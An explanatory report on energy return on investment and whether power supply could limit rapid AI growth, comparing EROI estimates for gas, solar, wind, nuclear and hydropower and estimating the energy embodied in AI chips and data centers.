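# Energy return on investment as a limit on rapid AI growth

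## What energy return on investment is and how it bears on AI

Energy return on investment (EROI) is the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy spent to build, fuel and run it. An oil field or solar farm with an EROI of 10 delivers ten units of energy for every unit spent on it. Energy analysts use the ratio to judge how much energy a society has left for other purposes after supplying its energy sector. The ratio matters for AI because AI already uses an amount of electricity comparable to the demand of a large American state, and that use is growing by half or more each year. Whether energy supply could limit this growth depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse, starting with power and energy.

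### Power, energy and the ratio

Power is the rate at which energy flows, so energy is power multiplied by time. Engineers size data centers and power plants in gigawatts (GW, a billion watts) and measure their annual use or output in terawatt-hours (TWh, a trillion watt-hours). A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh in a year, because a year has 8,760 hours. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the computing hardware at New Carlisle, a campus that Amazon and the AI company Anthropic use, at about 1,037 megawatts, or just over 1 GW. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

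Power plants seldom run at their maximum all year. A plant's capacity factor is its average output divided by its maximum rated output. A 1 GW wind farm with a capacity factor of 34 percent would produce about 3 TWh a year. Three such farms would generate roughly as much electricity in a year as New Carlisle's computers use, but they would fall short when the wind drops because the computers keep running.

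It also took energy to smelt the farm's steel, fire its cement and haul its towers into place. The total energy used to build the farm, from raw materials to installation, is its embodied energy. Suppose this is 6 TWh, and upkeep takes another 3 TWh over thirty years (the figures are chosen for easy division). The farm then delivers 90 TWh against 9 TWh invested, an EROI of 10. Its net energy, the energy delivered minus the energy invested, is 81 TWh. Its energy payback time, the years it must run to produce as much energy as went into building it, is 6 TWh divided by its annual output of 3 TWh, or two years.

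EROI counts as input only the energy people use to obtain energy. That includes the diesel burned by a coal mine's trucks, but not the energy in the coal or the wind itself. EROI is therefore different from the efficiency of a boiler or turbine.

EROI also doesn't show when energy is spent or returned. In its first year the wind farm returns 3 TWh on an investment of 6 TWh, a ratio of about one half, and in its second year it returns 3 TWh on almost no further investment. Murphy, Raugei and colleagues (2022) argue in *Energy Return on Investment of Major Energy Carriers* that neither ratio should be called an EROI. They prefer "power return on investment" for a one-year ratio, since it compares two flows, and they criticize influential papers for treating the two measures as the same. The choice of measure matters little for a fuel such as gas, because producers keep spending energy for as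 long as they keep selling. It makes a very large difference for solar and wind, which take nearly all their energy up front. Anyone asking how fast a power system can grow needs both the lifetime ratio and the payback time.

### Where the idea came from

The accounting behind energy return on investment began in ecology, where systems ecologists trace how energy moves through a living community. An animal that spends more energy hunting than it gets from its prey will starve. Charles Hall, a systems ecologist at the State University of New York, applied this accounting to industrial society and popularized the ratio. It got the most attention from a 1984 article by Hall that made the cover of the journal *Science*. Oil was the obvious subject because drillers had taken the easy fields first. Each new barrel took more energy to find and lift, a change that didn't show up in a count of barrels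 produced.

Early work on oil and other fuels mostly measured energy at the point of extraction, such as crude at the wellhead or coal at the mine mouth. Murphy and colleagues argue for measuring it at the point of use instead, after processing, conversion and delivery, and illustrate why with three hypothetical fuels. Extracting 100 units of the best fuel takes 1 unit of energy, and extracting 100 units of the worst takes 4, so their EROIs at extraction are 100 and 25. If each fuel needs 9 more units for refining and transport, the EROIs fall to 10 and 7.7, and the best fuel's advantage over the worst shrinks from fourfold to about 1.3-fold. Comparing crude oil at the wellhead with electricity entering the grid, as some papers have done, is therefore close to meaningless.

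### The net energy curve

Dividing net energy by total output gives the share left over for everything else:

net share = 1 − 1/EROI

The term 1/EROI is the share of energy output needed to replace the energy invested. Doubling EROI from 10 to 20 cuts that share from 10 percent to 5 percent, which few users would notice. Halving EROI from 2 to 1 raises it from 50 percent to 100 percent, leaving no surplus. The last column below gives the total output a society needs to have 100 units left for other uses.

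| EROI | Share left over | Output needed for 100 net units |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 102 |
| 20 | 95% | 105 |
| 10 | 90% | 111 |
| 5 | 80% | 125 |
| 3 | 67% | 150 |
| 2 | 50% | 200 |
| 1.5 | 33% | 300 |
| 1 | 0% | no output suffices |

Analysts call the steep part of this curve, below an EROI of about 3, the net energy cliff. Because of it, most disputes over high EROI values are unimportant. Murphy and colleagues think it matters much less whether a source has an EROI of 20 or 40 than whether it clears some minimum.

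Researchers disagree about the minimum EROI a modern society needs. Published estimates generally run from 3 to 10, the range where the curve bends. Murphy and colleagues doubt that any single figure can be defended, partly because energy invested can be subtracted from energy delivered only if both are measured as the same kind of energy. Analysts usually record the investment as primary energy, meaning fuel as it comes out of the ground, but a wind farm delivers electricity, and a grid dominated by coal and gas burns about three units of fuel for each unit of electricity. Analysts usually correct for this by restating electricity as its primary-energy equivalent, the fuel that the existing grid would have needed to generate it. On a grid that turns 30 percent of its primary energy into electricity, this raises the hypothetical wind farm's EROI from 10 to 33 and cuts its payback time from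 two years to about seven months. On a cleaner grid with a 70 percent conversion rate, the same farm's EROI is 14.

A wind farm's EROI can therefore fall by more than half because other plants on the grid became more efficient. Murphy and colleagues accept this, but add that the minimum EROI an economy needs also falls, because electric motors and heat pumps waste less energy than engines and boilers. An EROI for electricity quoted without its convention may be off by a factor of three in either direction.

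### Why AI needs power

AI compute means the arithmetic that AI systems perform, or the chips that perform it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants, is a very long list of numbers. Developers train the model by using chips to adjust these numbers repeatedly, based on a huge body of text. According to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), training a leading model takes around 10^26 calculations, split across hundreds of thousands of chips to finish in a reasonable time.

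The final training run uses only part of the energy that goes into an AI model. Companies use many times as much compute on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release, and they also need energy to serve users. Ostrovsky estimates that answering a 100-word message on a free chatbot takes about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. That is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) cites an estimate of around 50 watt-hours for a single request to an AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, when the agent also reasons at length. The same article puts the training of Grok 4, a large 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 0.31 TWh, about 0.2 percent of the electricity that AI-focused data centers used that year. Serving users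 probably takes most of the total.

The chips use only about 40 percent of the power in an AI data center, according to the figures in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to other server components, networking, cooling and losses in power distribution.

Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean a period when AI capability grows much faster than before, usually because AI speeds up its own development. During a takeoff, training new models and running the AI systems that do the research both require compute from the same kind of chips. Running ten times as many automated researchers takes about ten times the compute, and the electricity to power it, unless better methods let each one run on less.

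### How much power AI uses now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, estimates that all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW to run. Demand peaks at about 31 GW in New York State and 19 GW in the Netherlands. The group counted the chips sold by the five largest makers, multiplied by each chip's maximum rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, cooling and everything else in the building.

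The 30 GW result is best read as an upper limit on demand at that date, because it assumes every chip is running at full power at once. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that the underlying count includes chips that buyers have received but may not yet have installed, and does not subtract retired ones. It also says that overhead roughly doubles the chips' power use. Using that multiplier would lower the estimate from 30 GW to about 24 GW.

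Thirty gigawatts running all year would use 263 TWh, but the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, estimates that AI-focused data centers used 155 TWh in 2025, an average of just under 18 GW. Much of the gap is expected because the stock of chips grew all year and few of them ran at full power throughout. All data centers together, including those for email, video and banking, used 485 TWh. Our World in Data compares these numbers with world generation of about 31,800 TWh, of which AI-focused sites used 0.5 percent and all data centers used 1.5 percent. Electricity is only about a fifth of the primary energy people use, so AI's share of primary energy was between 0.1 and 0.2 percent.

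The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecasts that world electricity consumption will rise from 28,600 TWh in 2025 to 30,700 TWh in 2027. Solar panels alone added around 600 TWh of yearly output in 2025, nearly four times what AI-focused data centers consumed.

No comparable worldwide count is available for late 2026, but every indicator has risen. Ostrovsky's figure for July is "tens of gigawatts". Epoch AI reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that electricity use at AI-focused data centers grew 50 percent in 2025, and projects that all data centers will use 950 TWh in 2030. The IEA's November 2026 outlook projects roughly 1,000 TWh under current policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre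 energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

Ostrovsky's forecast is much higher, extending present trends to 100 GW for AI data centers in the United States alone by the end of the decade. Even at 60 percent average use, that would be about 525 TWh a year, more than the 465 TWh in the IEA's central case for AI-focused data centers worldwide. The forecasts differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about how much bottlenecks will limit growth.

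A share of 0.5 percent could also become large if growth continues. At 50 percent a year, AI-focused data centers would use as much electricity as the whole world generates today in about thirteen years. If their use doubled every year, it would take less than eight. Even if neither rate lasts that long, a takeoff could turn a small load into a large one within one or two of the power industry's planning cycles.

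### Three claims about energy and takeoff

A data center uses energy and returns none, so it has no EROI of its own; the ratio applies to the power plants that supply it. The energy embodied in its chips and buildings is part of the data center's demand, which the surplus has to cover. Fatih Birol, the IEA's executive director, says in the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that AI is "still an energy taker" but is also becoming an "energy maker". He means that demand from AI companies is helping to bring on new technology such as next-generation reactors. Any energy those reactors deliver will count toward the reactors' EROI.

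The argument that energy will restrain a takeoff consists of three separate claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

One version of the claim is that energy sources yield too little surplus. If the plants that could power AI had an EROI of 2, near the net energy cliff, society would have to build two units of supply for each unit it wanted to use, so supplying a large new load would take a great deal of extra energy. Murphy and colleagues say that societies with low-EROI sources tend to be constrained in their growth. Whether the claim holds depends on EROI measured at the point of use, and their finding of ten or more for solar, wind and hydropower counts against it.

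Fast growth also consumes the surplus, however good the source. Suppose the owners of the imaginary wind farm wanted to double their fleet every year. Each existing farm would deliver 3 TWh a year, but each new one would take 6 TWh to build, so the fleet would run an energy deficit even though every farm in it had an EROI of 10. Whether a fleet runs a deficit depends on how its payback time compares with its growth rate. Builders can cover a deficit with energy from outside the fleet, and because AI uses half a percent of the world's electricity, a great deal is still available.

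The remaining claim is that power arrives too late. Even if surplus energy is ample and growth is affordable, a finished data center can stand idle because the utility has not connected it or a turbine has not been delivered. EROI has no bearing on this delay. A power plant that opens three years after the chips arrive can't run them during those years, even if its EROI is 50. The IEA and Ostrovsky both describe this limit in the current buildout. Ostrovsky reports that a shortage of grid connection points has pushed AI companies into generating their own power, mostly from gas. The IEA finds that bottlenecks in energy equipment and chipmaking have tightened since 2025, making the more aggressive near-term forecasts less likely, but that demand could exceed its projections after 2030 if investment clears those bottlenecks.

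## The energy return of the power sources that supply data centers

Data centers get electricity from gas, coal, nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants, either through the grid or directly from plants nearby. Published EROI estimates for these sources vary widely. Estimates for solar panels in Switzerland and Germany range from 0.8, which would mean the panels return less energy than is invested in them, to about 10. Estimates for gas-fired power range from about 3 to 28. Most of the variation comes from a few choices about what to count and from the age of the data.

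### How analysts calculate an EROI

Solar power's EROI is the easiest to calculate because nearly all of the energy investment comes before the panels start working. *Assessing the photovoltaic technology landscape* (Zhou and Carbajales-Dale, 2018) divides a panel's lifetime output by the energy used for the module and the equipment around it, such as mounts, wiring and inverters. One square meter of panel with an efficiency of 20 percent is rated at 200 watts and would produce about 6,600 kilowatt-hours (kWh) in 25 years at a capacity factor of 15 percent, the paper's worldwide average. The surrounding equipment took between 37 and 206 kWh per square meter in the studies the paper reviewed. If the module took 300 kWh to make, the EROI would be between 13 and 19, depending on the equipment. In a desert with a capacity factor of 25 percent, it would be between 22 and 32.

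The lifetime of the panels matters just as much. Zhou and Carbajales-Dale assume that organic solar panels last five years, so they count the energy needed to make five sets of modules for a 25-year system. Sunlight, equipment and lifetime vary so much that Murphy and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect a single EROI for solar power.

The EROI of a fuel must include the energy used at every step from the well or mine to the user. Clemson University's *Energy return on investment (EROI) harmonization*, the project page for the Murphy review, lists the energy used in delivery as a share of the energy delivered. Moving natural gas through long-distance pipelines takes 7.7 percent, and local distribution takes another 10.2 percent. Even gas that took no energy to extract would therefore have an EROI of at most 5.6 when it reached a household. The corresponding maximum is 8.7 for gasoline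 and about 10 for coal.

Real fuels lose most of their EROI on the way to the user, as the three hypothetical fuels did. One estimate puts the EROI of shale gas at 83 at the well, which means extracting 100 units of gas takes only 1.2 units of energy. Pipelines and distribution use another 17.9 units, which lowers the EROI to 5.2.

Large power plants take gas directly from the high-pressure pipeline and avoid the energy used in distribution, which raises the upper limit on their energy return to 13. The pipeline figure assumes a global average distance, so a data center that generates its own power near a gas field would get a higher return than calculated here.

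### What a review of 113 papers found

Murphy and colleagues searched five databases for EROI papers published between 2017 and 2020 and found 113. They discarded papers that covered other technologies, reused someone else's estimates or didn't explain their numbers. They recalculated the estimates in the remaining 31 on a common basis. They measured every fuel's EROI at the point of use and restated all electricity as its primary-energy equivalent, first for a grid with a 30 percent conversion rate and then for one with a 70 percent rate.

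Hydropower had the highest return by a wide margin. Nuclear, wind and the better solar results formed the next group, and all of these sources were above 10 on the 30 percent grid. Solar, wind and hydropower stayed at or above 10 even on the 70 percent grid. Coal and gas plants had returns of 10 to 12 on the 30 percent grid, or between 4 and 5 on the 70 percent grid. Changing the grid multiplies every electricity value by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

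Parts of the ranking rest on few papers. Of the papers that passed the screening, five covered wind, four solar, two hydropower and only one nuclear power.

The score of 10 to 12 for gas is too high for some purposes and too low for others. Murphy and colleagues assumed a combined-cycle plant, which uses a turbine's hot exhaust to make steam for a second turbine and converts 47 percent of the gas's energy into electricity. Their result implies that it takes 13 to 16 units of energy to supply such a plant with 100 units of gas, from which it produces 47 units of electricity. Dividing 47 by 13 to 16 gives an EROI of 3.0 to 3.6 with electricity counted directly, which seems uncomfortably close to the net energy cliff.

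However, that division compares electricity with fuel. If the plant had burned the 13 to 16 units itself, they would have yielded only 6 or 7 units of electricity. Gas supply therefore takes about a seventh of the electricity the plant could otherwise produce. With both sides measured as electricity, the EROI is between 6 and 8, which is lower than for most alternatives but well above the level at which net energy falls steeply.

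### Useful energy and the break-even for renewables

People use gasoline and electricity to get motion, heat and light, and devices differ greatly in how much of their energy they turn into these services. In *Estimation of useful-stage energy returns on investment for fossil fuels*, Aramendia, Brockway and colleagues (2024) extended the calculation of energy return to include the engine, heater or lamp. They used the IEA's energy balances for 1971 to 2020 to calculate how much energy the fossil fuel industry consumed for each unit it delivered, worldwide and in 153 regions. They added the energy used by the industry's suppliers, which they estimated from a model of world trade. They then multiplied the resulting energy return by the average efficiency of the devices that use each fuel.

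In 2020, fossil fuels had an average EROI of about 8.5 when measured as delivered energy, and about 3.5 when measured as useful energy, which excludes losses in the devices that use the fuel. The useful EROI of oil products was only 2.0 because engines waste much of their fuel. For natural gas it was 9.5, compared with 10.7 as delivered, because much of the gas is used for heating, which wastes less. Between 1971 and 2020, the delivered EROI of fossil fuels fell from 9.6 to 8.5, but their useful EROI rose from 2.9 to 3.5 because devices became more efficient.

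The team next asked what EROI a renewable source would need to match fossil fuels. Investing one unit of energy in fossil fuels yields their useful EROI minus the useful work that the invested unit could have done itself. Investing it in renewable electricity yields the source's EROI minus 1, multiplied by the efficiency of electrical devices. Setting the two equal gives:

break-even EROI = 1 + (useful fossil EROI − fossil device efficiency) / electrical device efficiency

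The published averages imply an efficiency of about 0.41 for devices that run on fossil fuels and about 0.86 for electrical ones. The break-even EROI is then 1 + (3.5 − 0.41)/0.86, or 4.6. Aramendia and colleagues compared this with median EROIs of 11.4 for solar and 23.6 for wind from a recent review, and concluded that both deliver more useful energy than the fossil fuels they would replace. For the average fossil mix, this conclusion held even after adjusting for storage and discarded output.

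The fossil figures in this comparison are too high because they leave out the energy used to build rigs, pipelines and refineries. They are also based on flows within a single year, while the solar and wind figures cover a plant's lifetime. The solar and wind figures may be too high as well, because they come from studies that add up inputs process by process and miss some of them. Aramendia and colleagues cite work in which a more complete method raised estimates of energy use by 13 to 33 percent. Raising the inputs by a third would lower the solar median to about 8.6, still well above 4.6.

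The margin is much smaller against natural gas alone, for which the break-even is 10.6. But that figure reflects how well gas heats buildings, and data centers need electricity. Burning the gas in a power plant at 47 percent efficiency reduces the EROI from 10.7 for delivered gas to about 5 for electricity, less than half the solar median.

### Why one estimate for gas is so much higher

*Energy intensities, EROIs, and energy payback times of electricity generating power plants* (Weißbach, Ruprecht and colleagues, 2013) gives nearly the opposite ranking. Counting electricity directly, it puts the energy return of nuclear power at 75, hydropower at 50, coal at about 30 and gas at 28, against 16 for wind and 4 for German rooftop solar. These figures support critics of renewable energy, so the basis for the 28 for gas deserves a closer look.

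Weißbach and colleagues' reference gas plant would deliver about 775,000 terajoules (TJ) of electricity in 35 years. Building, maintaining and dismantling it would take 755 TJ, and supplying its gas would take 26,100 TJ. The plant's energy return therefore depends almost entirely on the gas supply, which by this count takes about 2 percent of the energy in the gas burned. They took the gas supply figure from a single life-cycle study and excluded the gas that leaks or is flared.

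Other methods give a much higher share. The inventory data used by Murphy and colleagues put long-distance pipelines alone at 7.7 percent, and the national energy statistics used by Aramendia and colleagues imply about 9 percent for the whole supply chain. In *Standard, Point of Use, and Extended Energy Return on Energy Invested (EROI)*, de Castro and Capellán-Pérez (2020) adjusted earlier statistical work to get an EROI of 3.9 for fossil power plants in general, including grids and indirect inputs. An EROI of 3 to 5 for gas-fired electricity looks much more likely than 28.

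### The dispute over solar

The low estimates for solar power come mainly from two groups, for somewhat different reasons. Weißbach and colleagues assumed panels in southern Germany that turn 13.2 percent of sunlight into electricity and last 25 years. A square meter of panel would take 2,102 megajoules (MJ) to make and install on a roof and would deliver 8,353 MJ, an EROI of 4.0. The estimate fell to 2.3 when they included spare capacity and ten days of storage in pumped-water reservoirs.

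Raugei, Carbajales-Dale and colleagues (2015), in *Rebuttal*, object to how Weißbach and colleagues treat energy units and storage. Weißbach and colleagues add heat and electricity together as equals. They reject multiplying solar output by about three to express it as fuel, because they think this turns EROI into a measure of how much fuel a plant replaces. Raugei and colleagues reply that heat and electricity are different and have to be converted before anyone adds them.

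The argument over how to convert electricity takes up much of the exchange but accounts for little of the gap between the estimates. Electricity makes up two-thirds of the energy invested in Weißbach's panels, so converting it consistently raises the input as well as the output. Multiplying all the electricity by three raises the EROI only from 4.0 to 5.1. Most of the remaining difference from later estimates comes from the age of the data, which describe solar factories in 2005 and 2006.

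Raugei and colleagues point out that a nuclear plant can't follow demand through the day by itself either, yet Weißbach and colleagues count no storage energy for it. Raugei and colleagues also argue that wind and solar partly fill each other's gaps in output. Whether to count storage depends on the question. An analyst judging one more solar farm on an existing grid can leave it out, but one judging a data center that would run on its own solar farm without a grid connection would have to include it.

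*Energy Return on Energy Invested (ERoEI) for photovoltaic solar systems* (Ferroni and Hopkirk, 2016) gave the most extreme estimate, an EROI of 0.8 for Switzerland, meaning that solar panels there would never produce as much energy as went into them. Raugei, Sgouridis and colleagues (2017) responded in a paper of the same name, replacing the inputs one by one. All energy in the table is in kWh of electricity, or its equivalent, per square meter of panel.

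| | Ferroni and Hopkirk | Raugei and colleagues (2017) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output when new | 106 | 120 |
| Yearly loss of performance | 1% | 0.5% |
| Further deduction for downtime | 5% | none |
| Output over 25 years | 2,203 | 2,827 |
| Making the system | 1,300 | 290 |
| Replacing faulty equipment | 90 | 3–20 |
| Storage | 349 | none |
| Labor and capital | 925 | 54–100 |
| EROI without storage, labor and capital | 1.7 | 9.1–9.7 |
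| EROI with everything listed | 0.8 | 6.9–8.1 |

The energy used to make the system matters most. Replacing Ferroni and Hopkirk's figure of 1,300 kWh with 290 kWh, and changing nothing else, would raise the narrower EROI to 5.8. Their figure came from old studies, one of which assumed about 16 grams of silicon per watt of panel, but manufacturers have needed less than 6 grams on average since 2013. Correcting the silicon assumption alone removes 416 kWh from their figure.

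Labor and capital are the next largest item. Ferroni and Hopkirk converted money into energy, using an installed price of 6,000 Swiss francs per kilowatt based on personal experience. Raugei and colleagues found an average of 2,800 francs for homes in Switzerland. They also argue that the conversion counts some energy twice, because the price of a panel includes the cost of the energy used to make it. The remaining choices have less effect. For example, dropping storage from the wider calculation would raise the EROI only from 0.83 to 0.95.

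Ferroni, Guekos and Hopkirk (2017) stood by an earlier paper's finding that solar panels in Switzerland and countries to its north are a net energy sink. This is hard to believe because their inputs were far from the industry's actual practice even then. A more careful low estimate comes from de Castro and Capellán-Pérez, who added up the materials solar power requires and calculated that it returns 7.8 times the energy invested worldwide. They put onshore wind at 13.2 and offshore wind at 8.7. Solar leaves a large surplus whether it returns 8 or 12 times the energy invested, since the share left over is 88 percent at 8 and 92 percent at 12.

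### Is there a minimum EROI for society?

Low EROIs would matter more if modern society needed some minimum well above 1. Weißbach and colleagues put that minimum at 7 by comparing prices. The United States produced about $15 trillion of output in 2011 and used about 20 trillion kWh of energy, which they round to 70 cents of output per kWh. Electricity sold for 10 cents per kWh. They infer that each kWh invested in a power plant is worth seven times as much as each kWh the plant sells, so a plant has to return at least seven units of energy for each one invested.

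The minimum EROI set by this rule reflects prices more than physical need. It would double from 7 to 14 if the economy produced twice as much from each kWh, even though a society that wastes less energy should be able to manage more easily with a low EROI. Cheaper electricity would also raise the minimum.

De Castro and Capellán-Pérez give more physical reasons for a margin. Well before EROI falls to 1, the energy sector absorbs workers and capital that would otherwise go to schools, hospitals and everything else. Societies also need a reserve for disasters, and some of their surplus always goes to luxuries. These are good reasons for a minimum above 1, but they don't establish whether it is 3 or 10.

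The upper end of the published range of 3 to 10 for the minimum EROI modern society needs is difficult to defend if EROI is measured at the point of use. Modern society functioned in 2020, when the world got most of its energy from fossil fuels, whose EROI Aramendia and colleagues estimate at about 8.5. Electrification would further reduce the required EROI. If heat pumps took over low- and medium-temperature heating, the break-even EROI for renewables would fall from 4.6 to 2.2.

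Any minimum EROI would apply to a society's energy supply as a whole. If the 0.5 percent of world electricity that AI-focused data centers used in 2025 had all come from sources with an EROI of 2, those sources would have needed to generate another 0.5 percent to cover the energy used to build and run them. That would be wasteful, but it would barely affect the rest of society. The effect would be much larger if AI used a fifth or a half of all electricity.

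### Energy spent before and during operation

Two plants with the same EROI can require very different amounts of energy during construction. In the reference gas plant of Weißbach and colleagues, construction accounts for less than 2 percent of the energy input and gas supply for 97 percent. The plant takes nine days to produce as much energy as its construction used. For their wind turbine, construction accounts for about 98 percent of the energy input, and the turbine takes just over a year to produce as much energy as its construction used.

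Weißbach and colleagues estimate that construction accounts for 13 percent of the energy invested in nuclear power, although nuclear is often grouped with wind and solar because reactors cost so much to build. Mining, enriching and preparing uranium take 61 percent, or 44 percent if all the enrichment happens in modern centrifuges. A reactor produces as much energy as its construction used in about two months of operation, regardless of how many years it took to build.

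The EROIs that Aramendia and colleagues drew from the literature imply energy payback times of 0.7 to 3.1 years for solar and 0.9 to 1.9 years for wind. A data center with a constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh a year. Solar panels that generated this much would take between 6 and 27 TWh to build, most of it before they delivered any electricity. A gas plant would take about 0.2 TWh to build, then 2 to 3 TWh a year for its gas supply. After 25 years, the gas plant would have used 45 TWh or more, while the solar farm would have used little more than it took to build. Solar therefore uses less energy over its lifetime but more at the start, which matters when an industry is growing quickly.

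### Estimates by source

The table lists these estimates, with electricity counted directly. The gas figures exclude the estimate of 28 from Weißbach and colleagues, for the reasons above. The nuclear and hydropower EROIs come only from their paper, as do the construction energy figures for every source except wind and solar.

Developers who generate their own power also use simple-cycle turbines, which release their exhaust heat instead of making steam with it, and gas engines, which are large piston engines. The values for both are scaled from the combined-cycle estimate, assuming efficiencies of 35 percent for the turbines and 42 percent for the engines.

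| Source | EROI | Construction energy per GW of average output | Largest use of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydropower | 50 | 16 TWh | Building the dam |
| Nuclear | 75 | 0.9 TWh | Uranium fuel |
| Onshore wind | 13–24 | 8–17 TWh | Building the turbines |
| Solar | 4–11 | 6–27 TWh | Making the panels |
| Combined-cycle gas | 3–5 | 0.2 TWh | Gas supply |
| Gas engine | 3–4.5 | small | Gas supply |
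| Simple-cycle gas turbine | 2–4 | small | Gas supply |

The solar range is probably too low for panels made today. Its low end is based on manufacturing in 2005 and 2006, and the newest of these estimates dates from 2024.

The simple-cycle turbine comes last because it burns about a third more gas than a combined-cycle plant for the same electricity. Its position in the table exaggerates the problem because most of the energy counted as invested is again fuel, while the output is electricity. Getting the gas to either kind of plant uses 9 to 16 percent of the energy in the gas. More than four-fifths of that energy therefore remains for other uses even when a data center runs entirely on simple-cycle turbines, so a low energy return is unlikely to be what limits AI growth.

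## The energy used to make chips, servers and data center buildings

Making the chips, steel and cement for an AI data center takes about as much energy as the finished data center uses in five months. The figure could be as low as six weeks or as high as a year, because chipmakers publish little about the energy used to make individual products. Most studies of AI hardware measure greenhouse gas emissions rather than energy.

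### From quartz to a working data center

The most important part of an AI server is the accelerator, a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI systems perform. NVIDIA designs the most widely used accelerators, called graphics processing units (GPUs), and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them.

Chip production begins with quartz. Furnaces heat it with carbon to remove the oxygen, which leaves fairly pure silicon. Chemical plants turn this silicon into a gas, distill it and deposit it as almost perfectly pure silicon. Wafer makers then melt it, grow it into a single crystal and slice the crystal into discs 30 centimeters across. *The 1.7 Kilogram Microchip* (Eric Williams, Robert Ayres and Miriam Heller, 2002), an early study of a memory chip, estimated that making wafers from quartz took 160 times as much energy as making ordinary silicon. But a wafer weighs only about 130 grams,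 so purification adds much less energy than the steps that follow.

TSMC builds a chip's circuits on a wafer in dozens of layers. For each layer, machines deposit a thin film, print a pattern on it with ultraviolet light (lithography) and etch away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. Many of these steps need a vacuum or high temperatures. The factory also has to filter, cool and dry the air in its clean rooms day and night, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC's *2025 Sustainability Report* gives an average of 34.7 kWh per patterned layer on a 30-centimeter wafer. Finer circuits take more energy per square centimeter, as Falk, Ekchajzer and colleagues (2025) note in *More than Carbon*, a study for which they took apart an older NVIDIA accelerator, the A100.

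Defects raise the energy per working chip, especially for large chips. The H100, the NVIDIA accelerator that recent studies cover best, measures about 8.1 square centimeters, and about 63 of them fit on a wafer. A standard formula gives the share that come out without a flaw:

yield = ((1 − e^(−AD)) / AD)²

Here A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. *Analyses de cycle de vie de GPU pour l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), a study by the French environment agency ADEME, uses a D of 0.1. At that rate, 47 percent of H100 chips would be flawless, or about 30 per wafer. If the chip needs 80 layers, a plausible number for its generation, each wafer takes about 2,800 kWh. That comes to 93 kWh per flawless chip, or 44 kWh per chip if NVIDIA could sell all the flawed ones too by switching off their damaged parts.

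The H100 also carries 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, made of thin memory chips stacked and wired together through the silicon. Other factories make these chips on separate wafers. A packaging plant then mounts the memory stacks and the processor side by side on another piece of silicon, and a fault at this stage can waste all the good chips in the package. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100*, which covers a board with eight H100s, attributes 42 percent of the board's manufacturing emissions to memory, 25 percent to the processors and other logic chips, and 18 percent to cooling parts such as heat sinks.

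Server makers add ordinary processors, more memory, power supplies and a metal case. The data center's owner connects the servers with network switches and cables, and puts them in a steel and concrete building with chillers, pumps, transformers, batteries and backup generators.

### Two ways to count the energy

Analysts can estimate embodied energy by adding up the energy used in every step of production. Schneider, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, added up emissions in the same way for Google's own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs). They listed the components of each server, combined suppliers' data with a computer model of a chip factory, and took some equipment apart to check that the list was complete.

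This method measures the listed steps precisely but misses everything else. ADEME's study, for example, leaves out the energy used to build and maintain chip factories and their machines. TSMC's accounts suggest that such omissions can be large. In 2025 the company changed which outside activities it counts, and it now lists equipment purchases among the main sources of emissions. Its reported emissions from suppliers and other outside activities rose from 8.2 million metric tons in 2024 to 36.3 million in 2025, while its electricity use rose 13 percent. Some of the 2025 total belongs to chips that TSMC will make in later years, because companies report the emissions from making a new machine in the year they buy it.

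The other method uses input-output tables, which show how much each industry buys from every other industry. An analyst multiplies the price of a product by the energy its industry uses per dollar of output, including the energy used by suppliers, their suppliers and so on. This covers the whole supply chain, but the result is an average over everything the industry sells.

Average energy use per dollar is a poor guide to the energy used to make AI chips because so much of their price pays for design and profit. Suppose an accelerator sells for $30,000. At the American average of 70 cents of output per kWh, which Weißbach and colleagues used to set their minimum EROI, it would account for about 43,000 kWh of fuel, or 14,000 kWh of electricity. That is at least 30 times as much as any estimate made by adding up the energy used in each manufacturing process. A table with a separate row for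 semiconductors would give a better estimate, but it would still assign the same energy to a dollar spent on an H100 as to a dollar spent on a cheap chip for a washing machine.

The lower estimates are therefore much closer to the truth, though they leave out some energy use. For solar and wind equipment, more complete methods raised estimates of energy use by 13 to 33 percent. No comparable correction exists for AI hardware, so the central estimate below adds a third to account for the omitted energy.

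### From carbon emissions to energy

Studies of AI hardware usually report kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), which counts each greenhouse gas as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. If all the emissions came from generating electricity, the conversion to energy would be simple:

energy used = carbon footprint / carbon intensity of the factory's grid

NVIDIA puts the carbon footprint of its eight-GPU board at 1,312 kg, or 164 kg per H100. TSMC uses a carbon intensity of 0.474 kg per kWh for Taiwan's grid. If all the emissions came from electricity at that intensity, making one H100 would take 346 kWh.

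This result is too high because chip factories also emit fluorinated gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and don't come from energy use. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) finds that these gases make manufacturing a larger share of AI hardware's emissions than of its energy use.

ADEME's study reports both emissions and fuel use, so the error can be measured. Making an A100 emitted 126 kg and used 1,680 megajoules (MJ) of fuel. In the study's American scenario, generating one kWh of electricity takes 11.6 MJ, so the fuel was equivalent to 145 kWh of electricity. Dividing the emissions by the carbon intensity of Taiwan's grid gives 266 kWh instead. For the GH200, which combines an H100 with an ordinary processor, the same two methods give 317 and 603 kWh.

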